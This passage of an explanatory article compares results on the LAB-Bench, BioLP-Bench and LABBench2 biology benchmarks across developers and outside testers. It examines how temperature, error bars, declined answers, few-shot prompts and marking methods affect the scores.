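Both gaps are within the margin of about 10 points. Even with a thousand questions, readers would need to know whether Grok 4.20 could crop the figures to tell which row is the fair comparison, and xAI could tell them in one sentence.

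### Several developers' models under one set-up

A single tester who runs every model can avoid most of these problems. Several groups have done this with LAB-Bench or its successor.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab, contains the most detailed numbers. It reports results for 21 models and variants on the six LAB-Bench subsets that do not require images. Meta tested CWM alongside three other open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick. The AI safety organisation Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers and summarised its first results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. SecureBio runs a similar dashboard of biology tests for models from nine companies.

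The testers used different settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text.

| Tester | Models | Temperature | Software or search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI and UK AISI | o1, o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 for all | With and without |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 21 models and variants | 0.5 for all | None |
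| Meta | CWM and three other open models | From 0 to 1, depending on the model | With and without, on SeqQA and LitQA2 |
| Laurent and colleagues | Several, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | Not stated | With and without |

Identical settings can be unfair, because a temperature of 0.5 might suit one model but lower another's score. Meta instead ran each model with settings its developer had recommended or used, tried several sets of instructions and reported the highest results. These results are closer to what a determined user could achieve, but they also depend on how hard the tester tried with each model.

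In the November 2024 tests, US AISI and UK AISI tuned their prompts and software mainly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model under review, to avoid underestimating it. They warned that this tuning could produce arbitrary differences between models, especially small differences. A month later, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* described o1 as generally comparable to the best of the other models on the biology questions.

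Readers of these charts also need to check what the error bars mean, because the institutes' bars show one standard error and Meta's show a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. If two models have the same standard error, their one-standard-error bars may not touch even when the difference between their scores is within the 95% margin of error for that difference.

Meta found that all four models scored below the human testers on ProtocolQA and SeqQA, and that CWM was level with the others or behind them. Meta had an interest in that result because it had argued for releasing CWM on the grounds that the model would add little to what people could already download. But it made some effort to score CWM fairly. When CWM or Llama 4 Maverick answered in the wrong format, Meta used another language model to identify the intended option. Without that step, both models could have looked worse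 at biology than they were.

### The Shanghai results

The table shows a selection of the Shanghai scores. BioLP-Bench is the troubleshooting test with written answers, and the other three are LAB-Bench subsets.

| Model | ProtocolQA | SeqQA | CloningScenarios | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 20.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.2% | 57.2% | 45.5% | 30.3% |
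| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% | 40.0% | 15.2% | 37.0% |
| o4-mini | 64.8% | 62.7% | 45.5% | 45.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 63.9% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 38.2% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 29.7% | 33.3% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45.4% | 31.7% | 12.1% | 12.0% |

The scores of the two Llama models suggest that accuracy can be misleading when models may decline to answer. The 405B version is about fifty times larger than the 8B version, but the small one scored 21 points higher on CloningScenarios and 17 points higher on LitQA2, the subset on finding facts in papers. On BioLP-Bench, which has no options to guess from, the large model was clearly ahead. Most likely, the small model guessed when it lacked the answer, while the large one chose "Insufficient information". Several other models scored below 5% on SuppQA, far less than guessing would give,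 so they must have declined most of its questions. Testing models with the same set-up does not remove this problem if they can still decline. The US institute's main tests avoided it by making every model choose an answer.

Turning on the thinking setting raised the ProtocolQA score of Qwen-3-8b, a small model, from 29.6% to 52.8%. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

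These scores are also stronger evidence for Ivanov's worry that ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench do not measure the same thing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 points higher than o4-mini on ProtocolQA but 24 points lower on BioLP-Bench. The first gap is about as large as its margin, and the second is several times larger than its margin. The same researchers tested both models on both tests, so a difference between laboratories cannot explain the reversal. Part of the reason may be that ProtocolQA is multiple choice, while BioLP-Bench requires a written answer.

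### When outside scores and developers' scores disagree

GPT-4o has scores from both OpenAI and the Shanghai researchers.

| Subset | OpenAI, September 2024 | Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 54.6% | 3 questions out of 108 |
| CloningScenarios | 39.4% | 18.2% | 7 questions out of 33 |

The ProtocolQA scores are close, considering that OpenAI used a vote over 32 answers and the Shanghai researchers asked each question once. Ivanov's score for GPT-4o, 53%, is close to both.

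The two cloning scores differ by 21 points, almost exactly the margin of error for two separate tests. But both testers presumably used the same 33 public questions and nearly the same model, so the choice of questions should have affected both scores about equally, and something else probably caused the gap.

The model version might explain the lower cloning score. The Shanghai researchers used a version from November 2024, released after OpenAI published its card. But it would be odd for an update to halve the cloning score and leave the ProtocolQA score almost unchanged.

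The vote is another possible explanation, but the Shanghai researchers may have used one too. They ran the cloning questions three times, and 20 of their 21 cloning scores match a whole number of right answers out of 33. An average of three runs would match a whole number only about a third of the time. If they counted the majority result for each question, the two methods were more alike than they seem.

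Declined questions are a better explanation. With four options besides "Insufficient information", guessing would give 25%, so a score of 18.2% suggests that GPT-4o often declined. If it declined 16 questions, guessing on them would have added about four right answers, bringing its total to 10. OpenAI's 13 would then be only three higher. This explanation is speculative because OpenAI did not state how it handled declined questions, but it would explain why the testers disagree on the hardest subset and agree on an easier one.

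Claude Sonnet 4 shows a similar pattern. According to Anthropic, it came close to the human scores of 79% on SeqQA and 60% on CloningScenarios. The Shanghai researchers measured 62.5% and 33.3%, with thinking turned off. Thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores by about 10 points on SeqQA and 6 on CloningScenarios. The same gains would take Sonnet 4 to about 72% and 39%, which roughly fits Anthropic's description for SeqQA but not for CloningScenarios. Anthropic also put example questions with answers in the prompt, which may have made the model less likely to decline to answer.

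Concordia AI's results partly disagree with Anthropic's as well. Both found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the human score on CloningScenarios. Anthropic reported the same for SeqQA, but the best SeqQA score in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* is 71.5%, by GPT-5. If Concordia AI ran Sonnet 4.5 on SeqQA, the model scored at least 7 points below the human score. With 600 questions, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic's ten example questions are again a plausible cause.

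In all three cases the developer's score is higher. This doesn't show that developers exaggerate, because a company testing for danger should try to get the best performance it can, and an outside group testing 21 models has less time to spend on each. But comparing a developer's score for its own model with an outsider's score for a rival model would be misleading.

### LABBench2 and the problem of marking

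Laurent and colleagues ran models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on LABBench2, which removes the answer options. Models can no longer guess between options, but their answers are harder to mark. For ProtocolQA2, the new set of troubleshooting questions, Laurent and colleagues told the models to return only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. A tester who left out that instruction could get different scores from the same models.

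Using the same set-up for every model can also put one at a disadvantage by accident. Some of the DNA questions supply the sequence in a file, and OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.2 Pro did not accept the necessary file types. Laurent and colleagues point out that this artificially lowered the model's scores on those questions. Someone who saw only the chart could conclude that GPT-5.2 Pro was bad at working with DNA sequences.

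Many of the new sequence questions have more than one right answer. If the task is to design primers that copy a certain gene, dozens of pairs might work. Laurent and colleagues therefore wrote programs that check whether a design works, for instance by simulating the copying reaction. A tester who instead compares each answer with a single reference answer will mark some good designs wrong.

*Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) suggests how much the marking method could affect scores. Bioinfoysis is a biology system that runs on top of an existing language model, and its developers tested it with four families of models on these sequence questions. They reviewed 91 answers by hand and judged 28 wrong, so a strict comparison with the reference might have rejected up to 63 acceptable answers. If all 91 came from one run through the 400 questions, the marking method could change the score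 by as much as 16 points.

Bioinfoysis scored higher than the underlying model alone in all four families under the revised marking. It would be better if someone other than its makers had done the review, because they had an interest in accepting their own system's answers. This comparison is still sound if both had the same marking. Comparing either score with one from Laurent and colleagues is riskier, because the marking differs even if the questions are the same.
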